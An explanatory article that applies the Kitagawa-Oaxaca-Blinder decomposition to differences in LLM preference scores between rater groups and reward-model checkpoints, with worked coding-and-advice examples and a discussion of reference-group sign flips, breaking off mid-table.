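# Attributing differences in human preference scores between rater groups and between reward-model checkpoints

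## How a gap in preference scores splits into two parts

A preference score is a number that records how much a person, or a model trained to stand in for people, likes an answer from a large language model (LLM). Developers and researchers average these scores over many answers and compare the averages between, for example, older and younger raters, this year's votes and last year's, or new and old versions of an automatic scorer. The two averages usually differ. Part of the difference can come from which answers each side judged or who judged them, and part from judging the same answers differently.

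The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a standard method in demography and labour economics for splitting a difference between two averages into these two parts. Researchers developed it to study death rates and wages. Hardly anyone has applied it directly to preference data for language models, so most of the evidence about how it behaves comes from other fields.

### The scores and who gives them

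Much human feedback on language models consists of pairwise preferences, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names are hidden until after the vote. Averaging such votes gives a share, such as the share of its comparisons that a model wins. A satisfaction rating is an absolute judgment of a single answer, either as satisfactory or not, or on a scale of points. The "both are bad" option combines the two kinds of judgment, because it lets a visitor who is comparing two answers reject both.

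A rater group is a set of raters who share something, such as an age band, a country or the month in which they voted. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to fill 22 demographic groups and had them compare 28 models in live conversation.

A reward model is a model that learns from human preference judgements to give an answer a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its place in a three-step recipe. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high ratings from the reward model. The usual reward model is itself a language model, altered to put out one number for an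 answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, which is one reason two reward models need not share a scale. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two checkpoints of one reward model can score the same answer differently.

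An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating language models, and tests 21 judges from nine providers on about 541,000 judgements. Judges and reward models do similar work, but a finding about one may not hold for the other, because a reward model has learnt its scale from a particular set of human votes, while a judge works from a prompt.

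### Why the raw gap is ambiguous

Petrova and colleagues found that age divided their participants more than ethnicity or politics did. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Older people may want something different from an answer, or, because participants chose their own topics, they may have raised ones that this model handles less well. The statistical model behind the rankings separates the effect of age from those of ethnicity and politics, but not from that of topic.

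A gap near zero can be just as misleading, because its two parts can offset each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all Chatbot Arena votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over those months, the models improved so much that one drawn from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023. Voters also became harsher towards models that had not changed. Better answers lowered the share of "both are bad" votes by nearly as much as stricter voting raised it.

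The pool of raters can also change. Chen and colleagues cite older research on online product reviews, which attributed the falling ratings of unchanged products to a change in who was rating. Early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do, so the average rating can fall even if no individual changes their mind.

A gap between two averages can reflect differences in the items, the raters or the standards. The decomposition combines the first two into a composition effect, which is the part of the gap that comes from a different mix of items or raters, valued at one fixed standard. The standards effect is the rest of the gap, and analysts usually read it as different scores for the same measured features. Economists call these the "explained" and "unexplained" components. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) also uses "composition effect" for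 the first, but calls the second the "wage structure" effect because its examples are mostly about pay.

### Where the method comes from

A town with many pensioners can have a high death rate even if its residents are no more likely to die at any given age than people elsewhere. To account for such differences, demographers used standardization, comparing groups by applying each group's death rates by age, sex and race to one common population. In "Components of a Difference between Two Rates" (1955), the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference itself into a part due to the groups' specific rates and a part due to their composition.

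The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version of the idea in 1973. Oaxaca was estimating how much discrimination female workers in the United States faced. He split the pay gap between men and women into a part that differences in workers' characteristics would account for and a part that came from different pay for the same characteristics. He interpreted the second part as discrimination.

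In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) found that Oaxaca and Blinder did not cite each other's journal articles, and that neither cited Kitagawa. Blinder did thank Oaxaca in a footnote and cite a version of his work that appeared as a chapter in a conference volume. Blinder also mentioned a 1968 study by Duncan, whose decomposition technique he described as almost the same as his own.

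The triple name is recent. Oaxaca and Sierminska counted 717 uses in Google Scholar by September 2024, more than 600 of them from after 2020. Their 2023 working paper, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, called the name potentially misleading, because Kitagawa never framed her method as a regression and it covers only a special case of what the regression version can do. The two methods coincide when the outcome is yes or no, every measured feature is a category, and the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression to each group. This special case suits preference data fairly well, since an analysis of whether raters were satisfied, by type of prompt, meets all three conditions.

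Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's version needs only proportions and rates, not individual records. A platform that cannot release its users' votes could still publish, for each group, the share of prompts of each type and the satisfaction rate for that type, and outsiders could do the whole calculation from those figures.

The closest published work to a preference decomposition is a study of school essays, *Content vs. Form* (2026). It applies the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder identity to the gap in writing scores between students of high and low socioeconomic status, using a scoring rule estimated from the high-status students' writing as the reference. Its two terms are the content and the style of the essays, and the same scorer scores both, so neither term is a standards effect like the one that arises between two groups of raters.

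### The identity, step by step

We sort the ratings from two groups of raters, A and B, into kinds. A kind might be "coding prompts", or "coding prompts rated by people over 55" if the raters' features matter too. The features that define the kinds are the covariates. We write $p_A(x)$ for the share of A's ratings that fall on kind $x$, and $s_A(x)$ for the average score A gives that kind, and likewise for B. The shares describe a group's mix. The average scores by kind describe its standards, meaning the rule that links what someone rated to the score it received.

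Each group's overall average is its own standards averaged over its own mix:

$$\bar{Y}_A = \sum_x p_A(x)\, s_A(x), \qquad \bar{Y}_B = \sum_x p_B(x)\, s_B(x)$$

The overall average score is the sum of the average scores for each kind of item, each weighted by how often that kind occurs.

Going from one average to the other changes the mix and the standards at the same moment, so subtracting them cannot tell the two apart. A third number, in which only one of them has changed, gets round this. The counterfactual average is the score that B's items would receive under A's standards:

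$$\bar{Y}_{B|A} = \sum_x p_B(x)\, s_A(x)$$

Nobody observes this number directly when the raters are human, because A's raters never saw B's items. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same construction with two hospitals that have different death rates. The corresponding number is how much one hospital's death rate would change if it kept its quality of care but had the other's patients.

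Now subtract the counterfactual average from the gap and add it back:

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \left(\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_{B|A}\right) + \left(\bar{Y}_{B|A} - \bar{Y}_B\right)$$

Inside the first bracket both averages use A's standards, and only the mix differs. Inside the second both use B's mix, and only the standards differ. Writing the sums out makes this visible:

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \underbrace{\sum_x \left[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\right] s_A(x)}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p_B(x) \left[s_A(x) - s_B(x)\right]}_{\text{standards effect}}$$

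The equation holds exactly for any numbers, as long as A has rated some items of every kind found among B's items. Otherwise, $s_A(x)$ is undefined for the missing kind. This condition is called overlap.

This split uses A's standards as the reference standards for valuing the difference in mix. Using B's standards is equally valid algebraically but generally gives a different split. Kitagawa took the midpoint of the two. Her composition term weights the difference in mix by the average of the two groups' rates, and her other term, which she called the "residual", weights the difference in rates by the average of the two mixes.

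### An example with coding and advice

Suppose two groups use the same assistant and mark each answer as satisfactory or not. Group A mostly asks for help with code, while Group B mostly asks for advice.

| Kind of prompt | A's share of prompts | A satisfied | B's share of prompts | B satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Advice | 30% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The overall averages come out close together:

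$$\bar{Y}_A = 0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.66$$
$$\bar{Y}_B = 0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.63$$

A is ahead by 0.03, and a product team might reasonably conclude that the two groups are about equally content. The counterfactual average puts B's prompts under A's standards:

$$\bar{Y}_{B|A} = 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.74$$

The composition effect is therefore $0.66 - 0.74 = -0.08$. Group A asks more coding questions, which its own members find less satisfying, and this lowers its average by eight points. The standards effect is $0.74 - 0.63 = +0.11$. On B's mix of prompts, A's standards give an average eleven points higher than B's standards do. The two effects add up to the gap of +0.03, which is smaller in magnitude than either effect.

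*Content vs. Form* mostly reports each component as a share of the gap, a common practice that is easy to interpret when both components have the same sign. Here the signs are opposite, so composition would account for -267% of the gap and standards for 367%, which makes the figures in points more useful.

It would also be wrong to conclude that A is the more lenient group. The standards effect is itself an average, and the two kinds of prompt pull it in opposite directions:

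$$0.3 \times (0.60 - 0.70) + 0.7 \times (0.80 - 0.60) = -0.03 + 0.14 = +0.11$$

Group A's satisfaction rate is ten percentage points lower than group B's on coding and twenty points higher on advice. The standards effect is positive largely because advice makes up so much of B's prompts. If coding had made up 90% of B's prompts, the same four satisfaction rates would have given a standards effect of −0.07.

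Automatic judges show reversals of this sort in real data. Norman and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the labels in several benchmarks using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human preferences, Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-oss 120B (0.465 to 0.441). On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, it scored far lower (0.283 to 0.687). These figures measure agreement rather than preference, but averaging them poses the same problem, because any single figure for the difference between the two judges depends on how much of each benchmark goes into it. An analyst who reports a standards effect should report the differences by kind alongside it.

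### The linear form

Sorting items into kinds works for a handful of categories. It becomes unwieldy once the covariates include several features at once, or continuous ones such as the length of an answer. Oaxaca and Blinder's version replaces the table with a regression for each group. Suppose that the score of item $i$ in group $g$ follows

$$Y_{gi} = \alpha_g + x_i^{\top}\beta_g + \varepsilon_{gi}$$

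where $x_i$ lists the item's measured features, the slopes $\beta_g$ give the number of points that group $g$ adds or takes off for each feature, $\alpha_g$ is the score when all the features are zero, and the error $\varepsilon_{gi}$ averages zero for any given features. With $\mu_g$ for the average features in group $g$, the split at A's standards becomes

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \underbrace{(\mu_A - \mu_B)^{\top}\beta_A}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \mu_B^{\top}(\beta_A - \beta_B)}_{\text{standards effect}}$$

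The example fits this form with a single feature that equals 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for an advice prompt. A's intercept is then 0.80 (its satisfaction with advice) and its slope is −0.20. B's intercept is 0.60 and its slope is +0.10. The feature averages 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. The composition effect is $0.4 \times (-0.20) = -0.08$ and the standards effect is $0.20 + 0.3 \times (-0.30) = +0.11$, the same as before. They must match because a regression on categories reproduces each category's average, which is also how Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that the two methods give the same result.

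The split of the total standards effect into 0.20 and −0.09 depends on which category is the baseline. If the feature instead equals 1 for advice and 0 for coding, the difference in intercepts becomes −0.10 and the slope part becomes +0.21, while the total stays at +0.11. The 0.20 therefore can't be read as a general difference in generosity, nor the −0.09 as a difference over coding in particular. Fortin and colleagues discuss this as the omitted-group problem, after the category that the regression leaves out as its baseline, and they argue that it has no general solution.

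The identity holds without linearity, which is assumed only to make estimation easier. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) extends the linear decomposition to scores that are a sum of more general functions of the features, and Quintero and colleagues replaced the regression with neural networks and other flexible models. These methods all estimate the averages by kind, and the two effects have the same meaning in each.

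### Why the standards effect is a residual

The composition effect is calculated only from measured quantities, namely the two mixes and one group's scores by kind. The standards effect is the rest of the gap, so it is calculated without examining any rater's standards.

Fortin and colleagues note that two groups' outcomes can differ because of the rules that turn characteristics into outcomes, the observed characteristics, or the unobserved characteristics. Since a rule can reward observed and unobserved characteristics differently, they arrive at four terms: the returns to observed characteristics, the returns to unobserved characteristics, the distribution of observed characteristics, and the distribution of unobserved characteristics. The composition effect captures differences in the distribution of observed characteristics. Without further assumptions, the remainder combines the other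 three terms.

Two groups with identical standards can still have different satisfaction rates within a category if their prompts in that category differ. Suppose both groups are satisfied with 80% of answers to easy coding prompts and 50% of answers to hard ones. If a third of A's coding prompts are easy and two thirds of B's are, A will be satisfied with 60% of coding answers overall and B with 70%. For advice, suppose both groups are satisfied with 90% of answers to everyday requests and 50% of answers to specialist ones. If everyday requests make up three quarters of A's advice prompts and a quarter of B's, the overall rates for advice are 80% for A and 60% for B. These assumptions reproduce every number in the table above.

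An analyst who recorded only "coding" and "advice" would still report a standards effect of +0.11 and a composition effect of −0.08. One who recorded all four kinds would find a standards effect of zero and a composition effect of +0.03. The unmeasured difference therefore distorts both parts and can reverse the sign of the composition effect.

An assumption that economists call ignorability rules this out. Difficulty may still be related to the type of prompt, and it may affect satisfaction to any degree. The assumption only requires difficulty to have the same distribution in both groups among prompts with the same measured features. In the example, A's coding prompts would have to be as hard, on the whole, as B's. Whether that is plausible depends on how the data were produced, and it can't be determined from the scores themselves.

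Even if the items were measured perfectly, "standards" would cover more than one thing. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stricter judge, one who demands more before accepting an answer and one who reads more closely and notices more faults. They separate both from changes outside the judge, such as harder prompts, a change in how a company serves its models, or a redesigned voting page. A decomposition puts all of these differences, inside and outside the judge, into the same remainder unless the covariates capture them. Oaxaca ran the same risk when he originally interpreted the unexplained pay gap as discrimination, because any unmeasured difference in workers' skills or experience would also have counted as discrimination.

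The composition effect also needs careful interpretation. Fortin and colleagues note that decompositions quantify contributions "in an accounting sense" and need not reveal the mechanism. Here, 0.74 is what A's average would be with B's mix and A's present rates. A's raters would not necessarily reach 74% satisfaction if they were given B's prompts. The people in group A who ask about code may be experienced users who would also be hard to please when asking for advice.

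Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) give an example of this problem in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*. Earlier research had found that the wage gap between black and white men in a large American survey shrank by 72% after controlling for test scores. That analysis had left out the men's family circumstances in childhood, which may affect both test scores and later wages. After accounting for these, Jackson and VanderWeele estimated that equalizing test scores alone would remove 66% of the gap. The correction was modest here, but it could be larger in other cases.

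The counterfactual average also assumes that A's standards would stay the same if the mix changed. Fortin and colleagues give the example of trade unions. Abolishing them would change the pay of non-union workers too, so today's non-union wages are a poor guide to wages in a world without unions. The assumption may be even less likely to hold for human raters. According to adaptation-level theory, which Chen and colleagues draw on, people judge each thing against a reference formed by what they have encountered before, so if group A spent a year with B's prompts, its standards might change.

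A saved checkpoint of a reward model does not adapt in this way. Its weights are fixed, and an engineer can run it on every answer that another checkpoint scored, which gives the counterfactual average directly, without estimation. If both checkpoints score the same answers, the mix is identical, no hidden difference in difficulty remains, and the composition effect is zero. The remaining gap may still not be a change in the model's preferences, because the two checkpoints' scores may differ only by a constant offset.

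## Whose standards are used as the reference

The composition effect of −0.08 in the coding-and-advice example values the difference in mix at group A's satisfaction rates. Group B's rates would serve just as well. They give a counterfactual average for A's prompts under B's standards:

$$\bar{Y}_{A|B} = 0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.67$$

B's actual average is 0.63, so the composition effect is now +0.04. A's actual average is 0.66, so the standards effect is −0.01. The two still add up to +0.03, but both signs have reversed even though the data are the same. At A's standards, A's prompts lower its average and its raters are, on balance, easier to please, whereas at B's standards, A's prompts raise its average and its raters are marginally harder to please.

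The sign of the composition effect depends on whose standards are used, because coding lowers satisfaction by 20 points in A and raises it by 10 in B. A's share of coding prompts is 40 points higher than B's, so the effect is 0.4 × (−0.20) = −0.08 at A's standards and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 at B's. Each group mostly asks for the kind of help it finds less satisfying, so either group's average would rise if it had the other's mix of prompts.

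The standards effect reverses because A looks more lenient than B only when coding makes up less than two thirds of the prompts. Coding makes up 30% of B's prompts, well below that threshold, and 70% of A's, just above it.

Economists call this the index number problem, and they have known about it since Oaxaca's 1973 paper. The amount by which the two references disagree has a simple formula:

$$\sum_x \left[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\right]\left[s_A(x) - s_B(x)\right] = 0.4 \times (-0.10) + (-0.4) \times 0.20 = -0.12$$

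This is the composition effect at A's standards minus the composition effect at B's, and the standards effects differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. The difference is zero if the groups have the same mix of items, or if their scores differ by the same number of points on every kind of item. For example, if A's raters scored every kind of item five points higher than B's, the choice of reference would not matter.

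The composition effects at the two references can differ widely even when the gap is small. Quintero and colleagues construct a case in which the gap is 1 but the composition effect is 51 at one reference and −49 at the other. The difference cannot be that large for satisfaction rates, because every average lies between 0 and 1.

### Sign flips in hospital and census data

Analysts had long known that the choice of reference changes the size of the two effects. To see whether it also changes the conclusions, Quintero and colleagues counted how often an effect is positive under one group's standards and negative under the other's, which they call a sign flip. Their main data cover 3,429 intensive-care patients. The gap is the difference between men's and women's in-hospital death rates, and the covariates are age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output.

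They decomposed this gap in 139 overlapping subsets of the patients, using five types of model to estimate each sex's standards. At least one effect flipped in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. Both effects flipped in some subsets, so the counts below add up to more than these totals.

| Model | Composition effect flips | Significant at 5% | Standards effect flips | Significant at 5% |
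|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 11 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 9 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Neural network | 42 | 17 | 49 | 6 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 33 | 10 | 47 | 1 |
| TabPFN | 33 | 19 | 56 | 0 |

More flexible models produced more flips, so relaxing the assumption of linearity does not remove the problem. However, the counts overstate how often the reference changes a well-supported conclusion. Only 2 subsets for linear regression and 19 for TabPFN have flips that are significant at the 5% level, and a flip counts as significant even if only one of the two opposite-signed estimates differs significantly from zero. Also, 100 of the 139 subsets are random samples of half or 30% of the same patients, and many of the flips occur among these, so sampling error probably accounts for a good number of them.

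The study's main example is a subset of 816 patients whose heart rate on admission was between the median and the 75th percentile. In this subset, the men's mortality rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With linear regression, the composition effect is +0.021 at the women's standards, which suggests that the men arrived in worse condition, but −0.007 at the men's standards, which suggests that the men arrived in slightly better condition.

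Multiplying the published coefficients by the differences in averages shows where the disagreement comes from. The men were 3.9 years older, and each year of age adds 0.0039 to a woman's predicted chance of death, so the age difference contributes about +0.015 at the women's standards. It contributes almost nothing at the men's, because age barely affects the prediction for men. The men's temperature was also 0.36 degrees higher, which contributes +0.001 at the women's standards and −0.008 at the men's.

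The change of sign in this example is less decisive than it looks. The +0.021 is three times its standard error, but the −0.007 is smaller than its own. Logistic regression changes sign in nearly the same way, whereas the neural network, XGBoost and TabPFN all give a positive composition effect at both references. In this subset, the estimate depends more on the choice of model than on the choice of reference. At the men's standards, it moves from −0.007 with linear regression to +0.053 with the neural network.

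Quintero and colleagues also searched census data on American workers for flips. In the April 2026 version of their study, they reported one flip among 355 comparisons and concluded that flips are rare in practice. In the revised version, they used linear regression and found flips in 35 of 217 comparisons of log income and 60 of 183 comparisons of health insurance coverage. Eleven of the income flips and 33 of the insurance flips are significant at the 5% level, in the same weak sense. The insurance rate of about one in three is hard to call rare, and the change between versions suggests that the frequency depends heavily on how the researchers build the comparisons.

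### When an effect can change sign

In the linear form, the composition effect changes sign with the choice of reference when $(\mu_A - \mu_B)^{\top}\beta_A$ and $(\mu_A - \mu_B)^{\top}\beta_B$ have opposite signs. The standards effect, which also depends on the intercepts, changes sign when $-(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$ lies between $\mu_A^{\top}(\beta_A - \beta_B)$ and $\mu_B^{\top}(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. In the coding example, these two products are −0.21 and −0.09, and $-(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$ is −0.20, only just inside that range.

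The choice of reference can change the sign of one effect without changing the sign of the other. Quintero and colleagues simulate two groups of patients with average body mass indexes (BMIs) of 25 and 27. Each extra point of BMI raises blood pressure by 1.0 units in the lighter group and by 1.4 in the heavier one. The lighter group's average blood pressure is 2.4 units lower. Its lower BMI accounts for −2.0 of this gap when its own standards are the reference and −2.8 when the heavier group's are, which leaves a standards effect of −0.4 or +0.4. These figures come directly from the assumed populations, so neither sampling error nor a badly chosen model can explain the change in sign.

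To measure how common flips could be in principle, the study works out what share of all possible slopes would produce one. The argument for the composition effect is short:

1. Rescale every feature so that its average is 0 in group B and 1 in group A. This is possible whenever the two averages differ.
2. The difference in average features is now 1 for every feature, so the composition effect at each reference is just the sum of that group's slopes.
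3. Let every slope take any value between $-M$ and $M$ with equal probability, independently of the others. Each group's sum is then as likely to be positive as negative.
4. The two sums are independent, so their signs differ half the time.

The result does not depend on $M$ or the number of features. For the standards effect, the share is a quarter with one feature and approaches a half as features are added, because the slope differences come to outweigh the single intercept difference.

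In real data, slopes are related across groups. For example, a higher body mass index goes with higher blood pressure in most groups of people, and few factors that raise risk in men lower it in women. When the groups' slopes mostly have the same sign, the composition effect tends to keep its sign when the reference group changes. The standards effect keeps its sign if the group with the higher intercept also gains more from the measured features. This held in 230 of the 355 comparisons in the April search of census data and in none of the 139 hospital subsets.

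When there are several features, the composition effect can still change sign depending on whose standards are used, even if the two groups agree on the direction of every slope. Suppose one feature contributes +5 points to the composition effect at A's standards and +3 at B's, while another contributes −4 at both. The total is +1 at A's standards and −1 at B's. Most of the sign changes in the revised census results are in the composition effect.

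Nobody appears to have counted flips in preference data. They could be more common there than in medicine, because a long answer or a joke may please one group of raters and irritate another, which gives the two groups slopes of opposite sign. An analyst comparing two groups can check this by looking at their scores for each kind of item.

### Splits that avoid choosing one group

Several methods try to avoid choosing between the two groups' standards. They give the following results for the coding-and-advice example, where the gap is always +0.03.

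| Method | Composition effect | Standards effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's standards | −0.08 | +0.11 | none |
| B's standards | +0.04 | −0.01 | none |
| Average of the two | −0.02 | +0.05 | none |
| Pooled ratings, groups of equal size | −0.012 | +0.042 | none |
| Three parts, starting from B | +0.04 | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| Three parts, starting from A | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Shared mix | +0.02 and −0.04 | +0.05 | none |

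One justification for averaging is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total by averaging each contribution over every possible order. With two references there are only two orders, so the rule becomes a simple mean. Kitagawa's midpoint formula gives the same answer.

Quintero and colleagues object that the mean discards information. A composition effect close to zero can come from two small effects of the same sign or from two large ones of opposite signs. In the example, exchanging the mixes of prompts would raise A's average by eight points and B's by four, yet the mean effect is only −0.02, which makes the mix look unimportant. Averaging is harmless when the two references give nearly the same result, but in that case either reference could be used alone.

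Pooling replaces both groups' standards with one set estimated from all the ratings. With equal numbers of ratings, the pooled satisfaction rates are 63% for coding and 66% for advice, which gives a composition effect of 0.4 × (−0.03) = −0.012. The effect would be −0.06 if A had supplied nine times as many ratings as B, and +0.03 if B had supplied nine times as many as A. Its sign therefore depends on how many ratings each group supplied, which may reflect only the recruitment budget.

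Another version pools the ratings but gives each group its own intercept, so that a general difference in generosity does not distort the slopes. This changes the pooled slope for coding from −0.03 to −0.05, because A's generally higher scores no longer raise the slope for coding prompts, which A submits more often. *Reference parameters in Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition* criticizes this version because its reference slopes are averages of the two groups' slopes, with weights that depend only on the groups' variances. Coding prompts vary equally in A and B, so with equal numbers of ratings the weights are equal and the composition effect is −0.02, the same as with the average.

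The coefficient on group membership in that regression is a common estimate of the standards effect, and it too depends on group size. *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* shows that the estimate is close to the disadvantaged group's average loss when that group is small, and close to the advantaged group's average gain when the disadvantaged group is the majority. In the example, the coefficient is likewise +0.098 when B supplies a tenth of the ratings, close to the standards effect on B's mix (+0.11), and +0.002 when B supplies nine tenths, close to the standards effect on A's mix (−0.01).

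An analyst can also choose the weights directly. If A's standards receive weight $w$ and B's receive $1 - w$, the composition effect is $0.04 - 0.12w$, which is positive when $w$ is below one third and negative when it is above. Quintero and colleagues ask how to choose $w$. In studies of pay, economists sometimes defend pooled coefficients as an estimate of what wages would be without discrimination, but there may be no corresponding ideal outside the labour market.

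Pooled standards have one natural meaning for preference data. They are the rates that an automatic scorer would ideally learn from both groups' ratings if the training data didn't identify each rater's group. The −0.012 is then the difference between the average scores that this scorer would give A's items and B's items.

A three-part split keeps the disputed amount separate. It measures the effect of changing only the mix and the effect of changing only the standards, and labels the remainder an interaction. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends this method, citing Martin Biewen's arguments that the result does not depend on which factor changed first and that the method does not assign a joint effect to either factor alone. Naszodi compares the interaction to instant coffee, which needs both water and powder, so it makes little sense to credit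 the pleasure of drinking it to one of them.

Her own example is the share of couples in which both partners have the same level of education. This share can change because people's preferences change or because the supply of educated men and women does. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of preferences is negative by itself but positive when the interaction is added. France and Hungary each have a period in which the sign of the supply effect depends on how the interaction is treated. For the United States and Portugal, the choice of method makes little difference.

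The three-part split still needs a reference group, as the table shows. Starting from B, changing only the mix adds 0.04, and changing only the standards adds 0.11. Starting from A gives −0.08 and −0.01. The order of the changes no longer matters, but the signs of all three terms depend on which group is the reference. When the groups are two periods, the earlier one is an obvious choice. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the "pre-GPT" period as the reference for its regression version. There is no such obvious choice between older and younger raters. In the example, the interaction, which is the hardest term to interpret, is also larger in magnitude than the gap and either of the other terms.

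Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare standards on a mix of items that both groups share. They developed the method to find out why a prediction model makes more errors on new data than on the data it was trained on, but the algebra also works for preference scores. The shared mix $m(x)$ gives most weight to kinds that are common in both groups:

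$$m(x) \propto \frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x) + p_B(x)}$$

In the example, this is 0.21 for both coding and advice, so the shared mix is half of each. The calculation then goes from B's mix to the shared mix at B's standards, switches to A's standards, and continues to A's mix:

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \underbrace{(0.65 - 0.63)}_{+0.02} + \underbrace{(0.70 - 0.65)}_{+0.05} + \underbrace{(0.66 - 0.70)}_{-0.04}$$

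The middle term is the standards effect, and the other two are composition effects. Swapping the groups only reverses the signs, so the method treats them equally. It also compares standards where both groups have many ratings.

A drawback is that the composition effect comes in two parts, one measured by each group's standards. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between them can be "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest treating them as qualitatively similar. Adding the two parts gives −0.02 and reintroduces the cancellation that makes the average misleading.

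Separating the components of an accuracy drop was useful in the experiments because different components needed different fixes. A model trained to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under lost accuracy on the general population. Of that drop, 17.2 percentage points came from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data, so the model needed new data. When young people were over-represented but not the only group in the training data, more of the drop came from familiar but harder cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

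Another way to compute the shared mix is to take the smaller of the two groups' shares for each kind. This also gives half coding and half advice here, though the two formulas generally give different mixes. Cai and colleagues ran their employment experiments with both formulas and found similar results. They advise against a third formula, which keeps only the kinds whose shares in the two groups are within a chosen ratio of each other, because its results were sensitive to the ratio.

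### Letting a decision fix the reference

Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report the split twice, once with each group's standards as the reference. They see no general way to decide which reference is right. In their example of two hospitals, neither choice seems more natural to them, and they doubt that the two choices represent clearly different policy questions.

The opposing view is that a practical question can determine the reference. Jackson and VanderWeele show how to express Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions as effects of interventions. If an intervention changes one group's characteristics but not its responses, the analyst must value the change by that group's own standards. *Interpreting the Caste-based Earning Gaps in the Indian Labour Market* (2021) interprets the first term of its three-part decomposition this way, as the change in the lower-paid group's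 average earnings if its members had the higher-paid group's characteristics.

Suppose a company tests its assistant with a panel from group A before releasing it to group B, and will go ahead if at least 70% of answers to B's prompts are satisfactory. The panel would be satisfied with 74% of those answers, so the release would pass, but B's own members would be satisfied with 63%. The company needs the standards effect on B's mix, +0.11, because it measures how far the panel overstates the satisfaction of the people who will use the product. The alternative figure, −0.01, measures how A's and B's raters differ on A's prompts, which the company is not about to serve.

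Which composition effect to use depends on the decision. If the company moved some of A's coding questions to a separate tool, so that A's remaining prompts had B's mix, A's average would rise from 0.66 to 0.74. If it promoted coding to B's members until their mix matched A's, their average would rise from 0.63 to 0.67. These forecasts correspond to the composition effects of −0.08 and +0.04, respectively, and they do not conflict because they concern different people. Both assume that a group's standards stay the same when its prompts change.

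In the hospital example, too, specifying who can change what distinguishes the policy questions. A hospital that can change its care but not its patients should compare the two hospitals' care on its own patients, which means using the other hospital's standards as the reference.

Still, a decision often needs only one number from the decomposition. The release decision needs the comparison on B's prompts, not the composition effect. The relevant mix of prompts may also differ from both groups' mixes. If the company expects half of its new users' prompts to be about coding, a panel with A's standards would overstate the satisfaction of users with B's standards by five points. If it expects 80%, the panel would understate it by four points. Neither reference gives these figures, but the satisfaction rates for each kind of prompt are enough to calculate them.

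Many analyses are not yet tied to a decision. A team that notices a gap between older and younger raters may only want to know where to look first, which gives it no reason to prefer either group's standards as the reference. In that case, it is better to report both splits, along with the scores by kind.

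## Which features count as composition

The choice of covariates can change a split about as much as the choice of reference does. In the coding-and-advice example, switching from A's standards to B's moved 12 points from one effect to the other, and recording each prompt's difficulty as well as its type moved 11.

Suppose a company asks a pool of raters each year whether an assistant's answers to their own prompts are satisfactory. Satisfaction was 80% last year (group A) and is 65% this year (group B). Between the two surveys, the company recruited more experts, and both novices and experts began to write harder prompts.

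| Rater and prompt | Share last year | Satisfied last year | Share this year | Satisfied this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy | 60% | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| Novice, hard | 15% | 70% | 20% | 66% |
| Expert, easy | 10% | 80% | 10% | 76% |
| Expert, hard | 15% | 50% | 40% | 46% |

Within every row, satisfaction fell by four points. The rest of the 15-point drop comes from the mix. How much of the drop appears as a change in standards depends on what the company recorded. At last year's standards, the splits are:

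| Recorded features | Composition effect | Standards effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
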